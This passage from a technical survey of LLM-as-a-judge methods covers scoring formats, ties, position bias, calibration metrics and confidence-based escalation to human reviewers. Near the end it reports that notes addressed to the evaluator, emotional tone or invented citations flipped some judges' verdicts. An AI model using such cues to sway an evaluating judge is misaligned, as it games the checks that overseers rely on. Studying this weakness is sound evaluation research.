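Raina and colleagues had GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 rate how thoroughly each legal step was argued, using the same 1-to-5 scale as the law students. The judges agreed with each other more than the students did, with an alpha of 0.41 compared with 0.09. But each judge's scores correlated only weakly with the students' average, at 0.16 to 0.33. The researchers conclude that the judges' scores follow a pattern the judges share rather than human judgment.

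The second half of that conclusion is too strong. When three people agree as little as these students did, their average is mostly noise. By a standard formula for the reliability of averages, even a judge that perfectly captured what the students' scores had in common would correlate with their average at only about 0.5. GPT-5.5's correlation of 0.33 is respectable against that limit. The judges and the students also ranked the three prompts in the same order. The data therefore don't show that the judges were wrong, though the judges could agree with each other and still be wrong.

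People can share mistakes too, like the crowdworkers who trusted an authoritative tone. For a question of fact, someone therefore has to check a sample of the answers against evidence. The sample should include answers on which every judge agreed, because checking only the disputed ones would miss the mistakes that all the judges make.

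## Experiments that change only the response format

In an experiment published in October 2026, Gondara and colleagues changed only the response format. They used 15,406 answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which several models reply to each prompt and GPT-4 has scored every reply. There were 4,000 prompts, with about four answers each. Three judges (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.5-9B and Nemotron-3-Nano-30B) evaluated the answers in five formats:

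- a binary verdict, ACCEPT or REJECT
- a score from 1 to 5
- a score from 0 to 100
- a comparison with one fixed answer to the same prompt, which the researchers took from the upper middle of GPT-4's ranking
- a tournament, in which the judge compared every pair of answers to a prompt and each answer's score was its average result

All the prompts asked about quality, not truth.

### How many levels a scale is worth

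On a scale from 0 to 100, each judge used only 33 to 37 of the 101 possible scores. Between 75% and almost 100% of each judge's scores were multiples of five. DeepSeek gave 70% of the answers a score of 85, 75, 45 or 65.

Counting the scores that appear at least once still makes the scale look finer than it is, because a score that the judge uses twice counts as much as one it uses thousands of times. Gondara and colleagues instead calculate an effective number of levels:

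1 / (probability that two randomly chosen answers get the same score)

The effective number of levels in a judge's scale is 1 divided by the probability that two randomly chosen answers get the same score. If a judge uses ten scores equally often, two answers tie one time in ten, so the scale has ten effective levels. If it gives 85 to half of the answers, 75 to a quarter and 45 to a quarter, two answers tie with probability 0.5² + 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.375. The scale then has 1 / 0.375, or about 2.7, effective levels, although the judge uses three scores.

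By this measure, DeepSeek effectively used 7.0 levels of the 0–100 scale, Nemotron 8.2 and Qwen 9.9. A related measure that gives rare scores more weight produced values between 9 and 12. On the 1–5 scale, the judges effectively used 3.3 to 4.2 levels, so offering twenty times as many scores gave only about two to three times as many effective levels.

Some evaluators try to prevent the rounding. *CARE* (2026), for example, uses a prompt with instructions to use the whole range and not to round to multiples of 5 without a reason. But a judge that rounds less isn't necessarily a better judge. Nemotron rounded the least of the three judges, and its scores agreed least with GPT-4's.

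### Ties for the best answer

Ties matter when a judge selects training data, because the program has to choose at random among answers that share the top score. These are the results for DeepSeek.

| Format | Effective levels | Prompts with a tie for the top score | Chosen answer was also GPT-4's favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary verdict | 2.0 | 78% | 51% |
| Score from 1 to 5 | 4.2 | 60% | 58% |
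| Score from 0 to 100 | 7.0 | 45% | 61% |
| Comparison with a fixed answer | 2.7 | 23% | 53% |
| Tournament | 13.8 | 5% | 54% |

With binary verdicts, the other two judges also gave tied top scores on 77% to 78% of prompts. DeepSeek accepted about half of all answers, and a tie rate near 75% follows from that if its verdicts are independent. With four answers, the chance of accepting exactly one, and so picking a single winner, is 4 × 0.5⁴ = 25%. In the other 75% of cases, the judge accepts several answers or none, which leaves a tie.

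This is why the response format explained 97% of the variation in how often scores tied, while the choice of judge explained less than 1%. The researchers acknowledge that much of this follows from the design, since two replies given true/false verdicts will tie at least half the time whichever judge is used.

Picking an answer at random would have matched GPT-4's top choice 36% of the time, which is more than a quarter because there were often ties for first place. Binary verdicts therefore did better than chance, but worse than either scale.

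Someone who checked the formats with Kendall's tau-b, which penalises ties less than tau-a does, could easily have reached the opposite conclusion.

| Format | DeepSeek, tau-a | DeepSeek, tau-b | Qwen, tau-a | Qwen, tau-b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary verdict | 0.222 | 0.548 | 0.210 | 0.517 |
| Score from 1 to 5 | 0.344 | 0.527 | 0.337 | 0.533 |
| Score from 0 to 100 | 0.384 | 0.515 | 0.398 | 0.502 |

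Binary verdicts ranked best of the five formats for DeepSeek and Nemotron and second best for Qwen under tau-b, but worst for DeepSeek and Qwen under tau-a. Tau-a is the right choice here because it counts a tie as half right, and a program that breaks ties at random gets the order right half the time.

These results were judged against GPT-4's scores, not human labels, so a format could do well by reproducing GPT-4's mistakes. GPT-4's scores were also graded, which may favour judges that use a similar scale. The ties are partly due to greedy decoding, since ranking answers by the probability of ACCEPT would break most ties without changing the prompt.

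### Comparisons and position bias

The tournament produced very few ties but picked GPT-4's favourite less often than the 0–100 scale did, at least partly because of position bias. To measure this bias, Gondara and colleagues had each judge compare 500 answers with the fixed answer in both orders. They coded each verdict from +2 (A is much better) to −2 (B is much better) and split it into two parts: q, the judge's preference for the answer under test, and b, its preference for whichever answer is in position A.

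- verdict with the tested answer in position A: q + b
- verdict with the tested answer in position B: −q + b

The average of the two verdicts is b. For example, if a judge returns +1 in one order and 0 in the other, b is 0.5.

On average, b was −0.33 for both DeepSeek and Qwen, a mild preference for the answer in position B. For Nemotron it was +0.89, nearly the full step from a tie to "A is slightly better". Nemotron's verdicts also had little relation to answer quality. With position bias removed, its preferences correlated at only 0.10 with the difference between the two answers' GPT-4 scores, compared with 0.44 for DeepSeek.

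About a quarter of the comparisons in this format happened to compare the fixed answer with itself, so the only sensible verdict was a tie. Nemotron called a tie in 42% of them, DeepSeek in 96% and Qwen in nearly 100%. DeepSeek and Qwen showed their bias only when the answers differed, so a test with identical answers would have missed it.

The tournament always put the answer listed first in the dataset in position A and the one listed last in position B. With four answers, DeepSeek picked the last one 45% of the time and Nemotron picked the first one 68% of the time, when each rate should have been about 25%. Shuffling or swapping the answers would have removed much of this effect, so the tournament's poor results are not good evidence against pairwise preferences.

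However, pairwise preferences may also be more vulnerable to irrelevant features. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, added distracting features that a judge likes but that don't make an answer better. This reversed about 35% of pairwise preferences but only 9% of the judgments based on separate scores, probably because comparisons respond to small differences. This sensitivity helps separate two answers whose scores tie, but it also lets an irrelevant feature decide between answers of similar quality. The same feature may have too little effect to change a separate score.

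### Does the format matter after training?

Gondara and colleagues then tested whether better selection led to better models. They used DeepSeek's judgments to keep the top answer to each prompt, and then the best 10%, 25% or 50% of those answers. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on each selection and, for comparison, on random answers, the longest answers and the full set. They trained it three times on each set, producing 66 models. Four other judges compared the models' replies to 300 new prompts with the replies GPT-4 had rated highest.

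Selecting answers clearly helped. When the researchers kept 50% of the answers, models trained on those selected with the 1–5 scale had win rates 5 to 11 percentage points higher than models trained on random answers, depending on the judge. With binary verdicts, the gain was 3 to 9 points. But no format beat another according to more than one of the four judges.

Binary verdicts did worse than the 1–5 scale in all 12 combinations of judge and selection rate. The four judges graded the same models, so these combinations amount to only three sets of results, which is weaker evidence than 12 would be. But the experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than about 3 to 5 points, and it ruled out only differences larger than 6 to 11 points. The formats may therefore differ by a few points, which could matter to a developer.

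The formats led to similar models even though the training data selected with each was almost entirely different. At the 10% selection rate, on average only 2% of the answers selected with either of two formats were selected with both. One possible explanation is that avoiding bad answers matters more than finding the best one, and a binary verdict can filter out bad answers. Another is that this test was not very sensitive to the training data. Models trained on a random 400 answers came within 2 points of models trained on all 15,406.

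### Changing the numbers on the scale

Gondara and colleagues had no human labels, but Li, Zhao and colleagues collected them for *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (January 2026). They had 12 graduate students and six language models rate the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The items came from six benchmarks and included toxic comments, moral choices, summaries and answers to factual questions. For each item, the researchers averaged the students' scores and the models' scores separately. They then compared the averages using the intraclass correlation for absolute agreement, which drops when one group scores consistently higher than the other, even if both rank the items the same way.

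| Scale | Agreement between the two averages |
|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 |
| 0–10 | 0.805 |
| 0–100 | 0.840 |

Li and colleagues conclude that 0–5 works best overall. With only 150 items, its tiny lead over 0–100 could easily be due to chance. The low value for 0–10 is harder to attribute to chance, but the models may not be the cause, because the students switched scales too. The six men in the group agreed with each other less on 0–10 (0.836) than on 0–5 (0.904), and their agreement with the models fell much more than the women's did. To isolate the effect of the judge's scale, the researchers would have had to compare all three sets of model scores with the same human labels.

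The best scale also varied by task and judge. Agreement was highest on 0–10 for open-ended conversation and on 0–100 for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. Mistral, the weakest judge, did best on 0–100.

This study had no binary condition, so it can't show whether binary verdicts are better or worse than scores. It also doesn't show the effect of having fewer levels, because all raters could give fractional scores, such as 3.7 on the 0–5 scale, and the three scales differed only in the numbers at their ends.

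The choice of numeric range can have a surprisingly large effect on scores. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini grade the same answers on thirteen numeric ranges, including odd ones such as 0.74 to 1.48, and rescaled all the scores to 0–100. After rescaling, 14% of the scores differed by more than 10 points from those given on the 0–5 scale.

In another test, with a scoring range of 6.2 to 7.2, the judge gave 59% of the answers a 7.0, presumably because it is a round number near the top. Rescaled to a 0 to 100 scale, 7.0 becomes 80, so many excellent answers lost 20 points. On a mathematics benchmark, telling the judge to give fully correct answers the maximum score reduced the share of scores that moved by more than 10 points from 65% to 3%. On open-ended questions, the same instruction reduced that share only from 97% to 72%.

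Kim and colleagues also report that scores moved less on tasks with checkable answers, where 11.8% moved by more than 10 points, than on tasks that call for judgment, where 19.9% did. That gap depends heavily on how they sorted the benchmarks. They counted IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys instructions such as a word limit, as a judgment task, although a program can check most such instructions. Scores also moved more on IFEval than on any other benchmark. Moving it to the checkable group would change the averages to 14.6% and 17.9%.

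The order of models was much more stable than their scores. On the two benchmarks where the researchers checked, eight models kept the same order across all six score ranges compared. Changing the range therefore may not change which model wins, but averages from different ranges aren't comparable.

### One factual question in several formats

None of these experiments varies the response format on a question purely about truth. The obvious test is to ask a judge whether the Suez paragraph gives the right date and vary only the permitted replies. The software package from Bouchard and colleagues includes prompts for this in four formats, but their paper describes the formats without comparing them. In the related experiments, Bouchard and Chauhan used only the three-reply format.

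A few studies come close to changing only the response format. *SENECA* tried a yes/no prompt in place of its 0–100 score with a cutoff, and the results did not noticeably change. Both prompts included the correct answer, which made judging easy in either format. The study was also comparing ways to measure a model's uncertainty, so its conclusions could have stayed the same even if some verdicts changed.

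*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) shows how a coarser format can raise agreement without improving the judges' judgment. Two judges compared 100 answers with correct ones and scored them from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They gave identical scores to 93 answers. For another 5, their scores differed but were on the same side of 0.5. Converting the same scores to true/false verdicts therefore raised agreement from 93% to 98%.

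The same problem makes results from student grading hard to interpret. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) had Qwen 2.5-72B grade school students' answers to science questions, with a reference answer in the prompt. When the judge chose between correct and incorrect, it matched 76% of the human labels, with a kappa of 0.51. With five categories, it matched 57%, with a kappa of 0.34. The judge was also less consistent with five categories, giving the same verdict in all ten runs for 54% of the answers, compared with 86% with two.

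The researchers conclude that language models are good at binary grading and struggle with partial credit. But the five-category format also made the task harder, because it includes "contradictory" and "irrelevant", and a judge can confuse those two while being confident that the answer is wrong. The categories also don't form an ordered scale. A fairer test would merge the five-category verdicts into correct and incorrect and check whether they match the human labels more or less often than the original binary verdicts. If they match more often, the extra categories help the judge even when the evaluator only wants to know whether the answer is right.

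### The practitioners' case for pass/fail

Gondara and colleagues recommend a scale of 1–5 or 0–100 over a binary verdict. Hamel Husain, who teaches engineers to evaluate their AI systems, has been giving many people who build AI products the opposite advice. In an early version, summarised by Willison (2024), one expert in the subject answers yes or no to whether the AI achieved the desired outcome and writes a critique explaining why. Using one expert keeps the labels consistent, and the critique preserves the detail that the verdict leaves out.

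In *AI Evals*, a guide on hamel.dev, Husain argues that pass/fail labels are quicker than a 1–5 scale and force people to decide what counts as a failure. He says people using the scale disagree about the difference between a 3 and a 4, and often choose a middle score to avoid a hard decision. He also argues that detecting a difference takes more examples with the scale than with pass/fail labels.

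That last argument is doubtful, because a verdict normally contains less information than a score. If quality follows a bell curve and the pass mark is in the middle, detecting a small difference between two models takes about 57% more answers with verdicts than with exact scores. Husain could still be right where people use the scale so inconsistently that the extra noise in their scores outweighs the extra information, but that depends on the people and the task.

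The concern that raters overuse middle scores also applies more to people than to the judges above. DeepSeek effectively used 4.2 of the 5 levels on the 1 to 5 scale, which would be impossible if it had given most answers a 3. People's scoring habits still matter because evaluators need human labels to check the judge.

The grocery delivery company Instacart reached the same conclusion as Husain from its own tests. Jeff Wu, in *Turbocharging Customer Support Chatbot Development with LLM-Based Automated Evaluation* (2025), describes a judge that checks the company's support conversations against a list of true/false criteria. Wu reports that binary verdicts were more consistent than scores on a 1–10 scale, agreed better with people and needed less work on the prompts. He gives no figures for this comparison, so readers can't tell how large the advantage was, or whether it exceeded the rise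 in agreement that any coarser scale produces.

Binary verdicts also did not solve the problem of subjective criteria. Instacart's judge was stricter than people about whether a reply was concise, and the company now uses that criterion only to spot large changes.

### Checking a product or choosing an answer

Most of the disagreement arises because the two sides use the judge for different purposes. Husain and Instacart want to know how often a product fails and why. If 80 of 100 conversations pass, it doesn't matter that the 80 are tied, because nobody has to choose the best one. Gondara and colleagues do have to choose the best one, so when several tie for the top score, they have to pick at random. A company could sensibly use pass/fail verdicts to monitor its chatbot and a 0–100 scale to select the chatbot's training data.

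The two sides also mean different things by a binary verdict. Gondara and colleagues asked for one verdict on an answer's overall quality. Husain recommends a separate check for each kind of failure, and suggests measuring gradual progress by counting, for example, how many of five expected facts an answer includes. Instacart adds up its verdicts into a score for each conversation. Such a total can separate answers quite well. If an answer faces ten independent checks and passes each half the time, the total has 5.7 effective levels, more than the 1–5 scale had with any of the three judges. The total has only 3.2 if the answer passes each check 90% of the time. Gondara and colleagues did not test a checklist, so their results don't count against using one to select answers.

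It is still disputed whether a judge's verdicts match people's more reliably than its scores do. Husain and Instacart say that verdicts do but publish no measurements, and Gondara and colleagues measured agreement only with GPT-4. A study could settle the question by having one judge give both verdicts and scores on the same answers and comparing both with a single set of human labels. The scores would need to be converted to pass or fail at the best pass mark, so that the coarser format has no automatic advantage.

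Evaluators can also combine formats. *DelusionEval* (2026), a test of whether chatbots encourage delusions, has a judge score each message from 0 to 10 for how well it matches a particular behaviour. A program then converts the score to yes or no, using a separate cutoff for each behaviour that researchers chose with the help of human labels. These verdicts matched people's 78% of the time, with a kappa of 0.57. Evaluators can still use the scores to rank messages, and they can make the test stricter by changing a cutoff, without running the judge again.

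## Whether a judge's confidence matches its accuracy

A judge that calls the Suez paragraph incorrect may be nearly certain of the date or may be guessing. If the judge attaches a probability to each verdict, an evaluator can accept the verdicts the judge is sure of and have people check the rest. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, complain that researchers rely on judges' confidence without verifying it. Verifying it requires only the confidence of each verdict and whether that verdict was right.

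### Calibration error, Brier score and AUROC

A judge is calibrated if its verdicts are right as often as its confidence implies. For example, 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence should be right. Confidence here means confidence in the verdict, so a judge can be 90% confident that an answer is incorrect.

Suppose a judge gives 200 verdicts. It is 95% confident in 100 of them and gets 80 of those right. It is 60% confident in the other 100 and gets 60 right. To calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), an evaluator sorts verdicts into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of verdicts:

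(100/200) × |0.95 − 0.80| + (100/200) × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.075

The judge's confidence differs from its accuracy by 7.5 percentage points on average, and all of that error comes from the verdicts with the highest confidence. The result can depend on bin width, because overconfidence and underconfidence within the same bin cancel out.

Confidence scores can have an ECE of zero and still not help anyone choose which verdicts to check. This judge is right on 140 of 200 verdicts, so attaching 70% confidence to every verdict would give an ECE of zero.

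The Brier score is the average squared difference between the judge's confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. A verdict with 95% confidence has a squared difference of 0.0025 if it is right and 0.9025 if it is wrong.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means the ranking is perfect, 0.5 means confidence ranks verdicts no better than chance, and anything below 0.5 means wrong verdicts tend to have higher confidence than right ones.

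| Confidence attached to the same 200 verdicts | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% and 60% | 0.075 | 0.211 | 0.62 |
| 80% and 60% | 0 | 0.200 | 0.62 |
| 70% on every verdict | 0 | 0.210 | 0.50 |

Replacing 95% with 80% fixes the calibration without changing the ranking. The uninformative 70% gets a slightly better Brier score than the original judge, so a Brier score is hard to interpret on its own.

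Which measure matters depends on how the evaluator uses the confidence. If reviewers have time for 20 verdicts a day, a program can send them the 20 least confident ones, and only the ranking matters. If a wrong verdict costs ten times as much as a review, reviewing every verdict with more than a 10% chance of being wrong saves money on average. Calibration then matters, because an evaluator who trusted this judge's confidence would skip all its 95% verdicts, although a fifth of them are wrong.

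### Four sources of confidence

| Source | What it needs | How it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability of the verdict | An interface that reveals token probabilities | It can be near 100% on almost every verdict |
| A percentage the judge states | One more line in the prompt | It is often too high |
| Agreement over repeated runs | About ten calls per verdict | A judge can repeat the same mistake every time |
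| A probe on internal activations | Access to the model's internals, and labelled verdicts | It can be too cautious on easy questions |

In *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2026) compared three sources of confidence: stated percentages, token probabilities and agreement over repeated runs. They tested 14 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs in which one answer is correct and the other is subtly wrong. With stated percentages, the expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 12 points for Qwen3-235B to 74 for Mistral-Nemo. The weaker judges were still poorly calibrated with the other two sources. GPT-4o's error was 39 points with stated percentages, 45 with token probabilities and 47 with agreement over ten runs.

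Some of these accuracies look too low, since random guessing would score 50% and Mistral-Nemo chose correctly on only 20% of pairs and GPT-4.1-nano on 27%. The scoring may have counted more than wrong choices as errors, such as ties or verdicts that changed with the order of the answers. A judge that guessed independently in each order and had to be right both times would score 25%. If the scoring worked this way, the judges were still unreliable, but part of their measured overconfidence comes from the scoring rule.

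Newer judges are much better calibrated. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, had recent models state a probability with each choice on several sets of pairs, including JudgeBench. The expected calibration error was 3.8 points for GPT-5.6 with reasoning, 5.6 for Claude Haiku 5.5, 7.5 for GPT-5.6 without reasoning and 8.7 for Claude Opus 5.5. Some of that improvement comes from higher accuracy, since a judge that is nearly always right can't be very overconfident. But Opus was the most accurate of the four and also the worst calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which tested 15 models on answering questions rather than judging, also reports that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

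### When token probabilities stop varying

Many judges write an analysis before the verdict, and this changes what the verdict's token probability measures. In *VERDI*, Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026) studied judges that check claims against a source and reply in JSON, a machine-readable format. On their public datasets, GPT-4.1-mini gave its verdict token a probability above 0.999 in at least 99.4% of cases. By then the judge has usually stated its conclusion in the analysis, so the probability may show little more than how predictable the word "yes" is after a paragraph that argues for yes.

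The AUROC of these probabilities was between 0.37 and 0.52. For three Qwen3.5 models it was between 0.32 and 0.49, so those models tended to be more confident in their wrong verdicts than in their right ones. The researchers call these probabilities "anti-calibrated", but AUROC measures only how well the probabilities rank right verdicts above wrong ones, not how far they are from the judge's accuracy.

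Token probabilities worked better on some checks that the job site Indeed, the researchers' employer, runs on texts it generates. Their AUROC was 0.91 on whether a text made any factual claims about a candidate, and 0.60 on whether it promised too much. The 0.91 is uncertain because the judge made only about six mistakes on that check.

*VERDI* takes confidence from the judge's written analysis instead. A program measures the share of steps that agree with the verdict, the share of claims that point the same way, and the share of quotations that appear in the source. A small regression, fitted to labelled verdicts, combines these with features such as the length of the analysis. This raised GPT-4.1-mini's AUROC to between 0.72 and 0.91 on the public datasets, with no extra calls to the judge.

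The method has a blind spot, because an analysis can be consistent and wrong. On one dataset, at least 80% of the steps agreed with the verdict in 59% of the judge's errors. The measure can also penalise a good verdict. Under one of Indeed's rules, a single invented claim is enough for a "no", so if two of three claims check out, most of the steps seem to contradict a verdict that is perfectly justified. (Whether written reasons show how a judge really reached its verdict is a separate problem.)

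### Reading confidence from inside the model

A linear probe estimates the chance that a judge's verdict is right from the judge's activations, the long lists of numbers a model computes while processing text, rather than from its words. The evaluator records the activations at the last token of the judge's output, along with whether each verdict was right, and fits a weighted sum of them to predict that chance. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, trained such probes on more than 20,000 labelled pairs to minimise the Brier score, then tested the probes on held-out pairs and two unseen benchmarks. These are the ECEs for one judge, Llama 70B.

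| Source of confidence | Held-out correctness pairs | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage | 0.131 | 0.145 | 0.045 |
| Agreement over ten runs | 0.202 | 0.224 | 0.041 |
| Probe | 0.025 | 0.077 | 0.067 |

The probe was much better on the two harder sets and used about a tenth of the computation of ten runs. It was worse on RewardBench, an easier benchmark. The researchers attribute this to judges reporting high confidence everywhere, which happens to match their accuracy on easy questions. A probe that has learned to give lower confidence estimates than the judge then underestimates the judge's accuracy.

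Results for the other judges were similar but not uniform. For GPT-OSS-20B on JudgeBench, agreement over ten runs had a lower ECE (0.100) than the probe (0.126). Only the company that runs a closed model can fit a probe to it, so outsiders can't use the method on most of the strongest judges.

### Why 4 out of 5 is not a probability

A judge that scores an answer 4 out of 5 is rating how good the answer is. An evaluator could convert that score to 80% by dividing 4 by 5, or to 75% by rescaling the 1-to-5 range to run from 0 to 1. The choice between them is arbitrary, and neither percentage measures how often such answers are right.

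A judge's confidence in a score is separate from the score itself. A judge that gives an answer a 4 may be 90% sure that people would give the same score, or 40% sure, with the rest split between 3 and 5. The chance that a person would accept an answer scored 4 is different from both, and the evaluator can find it only by asking people. If they accept 130 of 200 such answers, a score of 4 corresponds to a 65% chance of acceptance.

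Researchers use "calibrated score" to mean either a score close to the average people would give or the probability that a person would accept the answer. You can't work out either one from the other. Suppose everyone gives one answer a 3, while half of people give another answer a 1 and the other half give it a 5. Both answers average 3. If the lowest acceptable score is 4, nobody accepts the first answer, but half of people accept the second.

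### Fitted maps

A function fitted to labelled verdicts can bring a judge's confidence closer to its accuracy. Temperature scaling is one such function, with a single adjustable number, T. It turns a confidence p into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), divides by T and converts the result back to a probability. With T = 2, a confidence of 95% becomes 81% and one of 60% becomes 55%. For the judge with 200 verdicts, this nearly corrects the overconfident half but makes the half that was already well calibrated underconfident.

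Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by a number a and then adds a number b. With a = 0.39 and b = 0.25, a confidence of 95% becomes 80% and 60% stays at 60%, which is the correction that judge needs. Estimating both numbers well takes more labels than estimating one.

As long as a is positive, neither map changes how the verdicts rank by confidence, so the AUROC stays the same. If a judge is as confident in its errors as in its correct verdicts, no such map will help an evaluator find the errors.

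The simplest way to convert a graded score into an acceptance probability is a table of the share of answers that people accept at each score. *Beyond Ranking* (2026) applies such probabilities to search. It compared models' probabilities that a search result is relevant with human grades, counting grade 2 or higher as relevant. None of the models was calibrated at first. Once the probabilities had been fitted, a program could use them to decide how many results to return for each search. With Jev, the classifier that returns only probabilities, this rule had an F1 score of 0.638, compared with 0.506 for always returning ten results. F1 rewards finding relevant passages and leaving out irrelevant ones.

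Win probabilities in pairwise comparisons need a separate calibration check. When a judge gives answer A an 80% chance of being better, people should prefer A in 80% of such pairs. A 60% probability is ambiguous because it can mean uncertainty about which answer people prefer or a prediction that they will split 60 to 40. Win probabilities from a Bradley-Terry model can't replace the judge's confidence, since they describe how often one model beats another over many questions and are the same for every pair of answers from those two models.

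### Intervals for ratings

An evaluator can put a range around each score instead of giving a probability. Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) do this with conformal prediction in *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*. In the simplest version of the method, the evaluator takes texts that people have already rated, records how far the judge's score was from the human rating on each, and finds the distance that covers 90% of the cases. With 99 rated texts, that is the 90th smallest distance. If it is 1.2 points, a new score of 3 gets a range of 1.8 to 4.2.

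The interval will contain the human rating at least 90% of the time, whatever errors the judge makes, provided the rated texts and the new ones are exchangeable. Roughly, this means they come from the same source, so shuffling them together would make no difference. The 90% is an average over all texts, so intervals could be right 99% of the time on easy texts and 70% on hard ones.

Sheng and colleagues used more elaborate versions, in which the width varies with the judge's token probabilities. When GPT-4o mini rated news summaries from 1 to 5, their preferred method gave intervals 0.69 points wide for factual consistency and 2.62 for coherence. Both sets of intervals contained about 90% of the human ratings. An interval of 2.62 points spans two thirds of the scale, so readers learn little from it except that the score is unreliable. On reasoning tasks with only about 200 examples each,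 the method's intervals contained about 85% of the human ratings. Moving the ends of the intervals to the nearest ratings that people could give raised the coverage.

The researchers also propose using the midpoint of the interval as a "calibrated score", meaning one closer to the human average. For the fluency of summaries, this reduced the average error from 1.98 points to 0.49 but raised the correlation with human ratings only from 0.22 to 0.33. The midpoint therefore mostly corrects the overall level of the scores and still separates fluent summaries from less fluent ones poorly.

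### Whether a map holds on another task

Labels are expensive, so evaluators would like to fit a map once and reuse it. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) tested this in 1,176 transfers between tasks that included mathematics, code, summaries and general knowledge. Each judge stated the probability that an answer was correct. The researchers fitted maps on 24 labelled answers from one task and tested them on 24 from another. They counted a transfer as harmful if the map gave a worse Brier score than the original probabilities. These are the results for the 448 transfers in their main experiment.

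| Map | Average change in Brier score | Harmful transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling, fitted on the old task | −0.052 | 34% |
| Temperature scaling, fitted on the old task | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature scaling, fitted on 16 labels from the new task | −0.171 | 9% |

Platt scaling probably does worse because its intercept, b, still reflects how often answers were correct on the old task. In a fifth of the fits, the slope, a, also shrank almost to zero, so the output barely depended on the judge's confidence.

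The average gains make all three maps look better than they are. The judges in this experiment were small models with an average raw Brier score of 0.414, while answering "50%" every time would score 0.25, so almost anything that pulled their confidence towards the middle would have helped. The one leading model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, started at 0.232. Platt scaling fitted on another task worsened its score by 0.052 on average, while Platt scaling with 16 labels from the new task improved it by the same amount and never made it worse. One judge isn't much evidence, but the result suggests that maps fitted on another task are riskier for good judges.

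Afrin and Shihab prove that a map can fail to transfer even when answers are correct equally often on both tasks. Suppose a judge gives half of the answers a 25% chance of being correct and the other half 75%, and is perfectly calibrated on the old task. On the new task the relationship is reversed, so the answers it gives 25% are correct 75% of the time, and vice versa. Half of the answers are still correct, but the calibration error has risen from 0 to 0.5. They also derived a statistical test that detects failed transfers without false alarms, but even with 1,024 labels it caught only 13% of them, so a few labels are better used to fit a new map.

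A map can also fail on the task it came from. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) fitted separate temperatures for Jev on small samples of three benchmarks. The temperatures were 0.65, 2.15 and 4.45, which would turn a confidence of 95% into 99%, 80% and 66%. On new items from the same benchmarks, the probabilities improved on HaluEval, a set of factual answers, and got worse on the other two. Many of HaluEval's labels are wrong, so the high temperature there may partly have lowered Jev's confidence to fit labelling mistakes.

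Recalibrating confidence scores can also change how many answers pass a fixed threshold. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, a program accepted any answer with a confidence of at least 50%. Platt scaling pushed many answers below that threshold, so the share accepted fell from 74% to 37%, and the total penalty for errors and abstentions rose. The threshold should therefore be chosen again after recalibration.

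### Models built to return probabilities

Researchers call Jev and its competitors typed decision models. TypeSafe, which makes Jev, says it trained the model for calibrated decisions but has not published how.

In October 2026, Lukassen and colleagues measured the calibration of eight such models on pairs of answers. On everyday user questions, the ECE ranged from 0.07 to 0.25. The worst calibrated model, Solar Decide, had an average confidence of 90% but was right 67% of the time. Some of the rejected answers in that set may have been as good as the preferred ones, which would make every model look overconfident. On questions where one answer was clearly better written, Kev 4B was right 99% of the time and still had an ECE of 0.20. A judge that accurate can hardly be overconfident, so its confidence must have been far too low.

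Subramanian got better results a month later with 14 typed decision models. The best four, led by the newest version of Jev, had ECEs between 0.019 and 0.031, lower than those of all four leading LLM judges in the same study.

How the question is asked also affects calibration. *Typed Decision Models* (2026) describes a task on which Jev was much better calibrated when it answered a separate yes/no question about each option, with the probabilities rescaled to add up to 100%, than when it chose among the options directly. A calibration figure therefore applies to a particular combination of model, task and response format.

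A well-calibrated judge can still be misled. Jev was the best-calibrated judge in Subramanian's study, but 23% of its correct verdicts flipped when the wrong answer included a note addressed to the evaluator. DReX-Max was almost as well calibrated, and none of its verdicts flipped. Lukassen and colleagues found that most types of irrelevant cue mainly flipped verdicts the model was unsure of. About 30% of verdicts with a probability below 60% flipped, compared with 3% of those above 90%. Low confidence is therefore a useful warning that most cues could flip a verdict, but an emotional tone, or an invented citation in the better answer, also flipped confident verdicts.

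### Sending doubtful cases to people

An obvious way to use a judge's confidence is to accept verdicts above some threshold and refer the rest. Setting the threshold at 90% to get 90% accuracy assumes that the judge is calibrated. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) instead uses human labels to choose the threshold, with a method that provides a guarantee.

Suppose the evaluator wants the judge to agree with people on at least 90% of the pairs it decides, and accepts a 10% risk of missing that target. People label a few hundred pairs. The evaluator starts with a high confidence threshold, such as 0.999, and counts how often the judge disagrees with people on the pairs above it. That count could be low by luck, so the evaluator calculates the highest true disagreement rate reasonably compatible with it. For 100 pairs, this upper limit is 9.1% with 5 disagreements, which passes,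 and 10.3% with 6, which fails. The evaluator lowers the threshold step by step until the limit exceeds 10%, and keeps the last threshold that passed.

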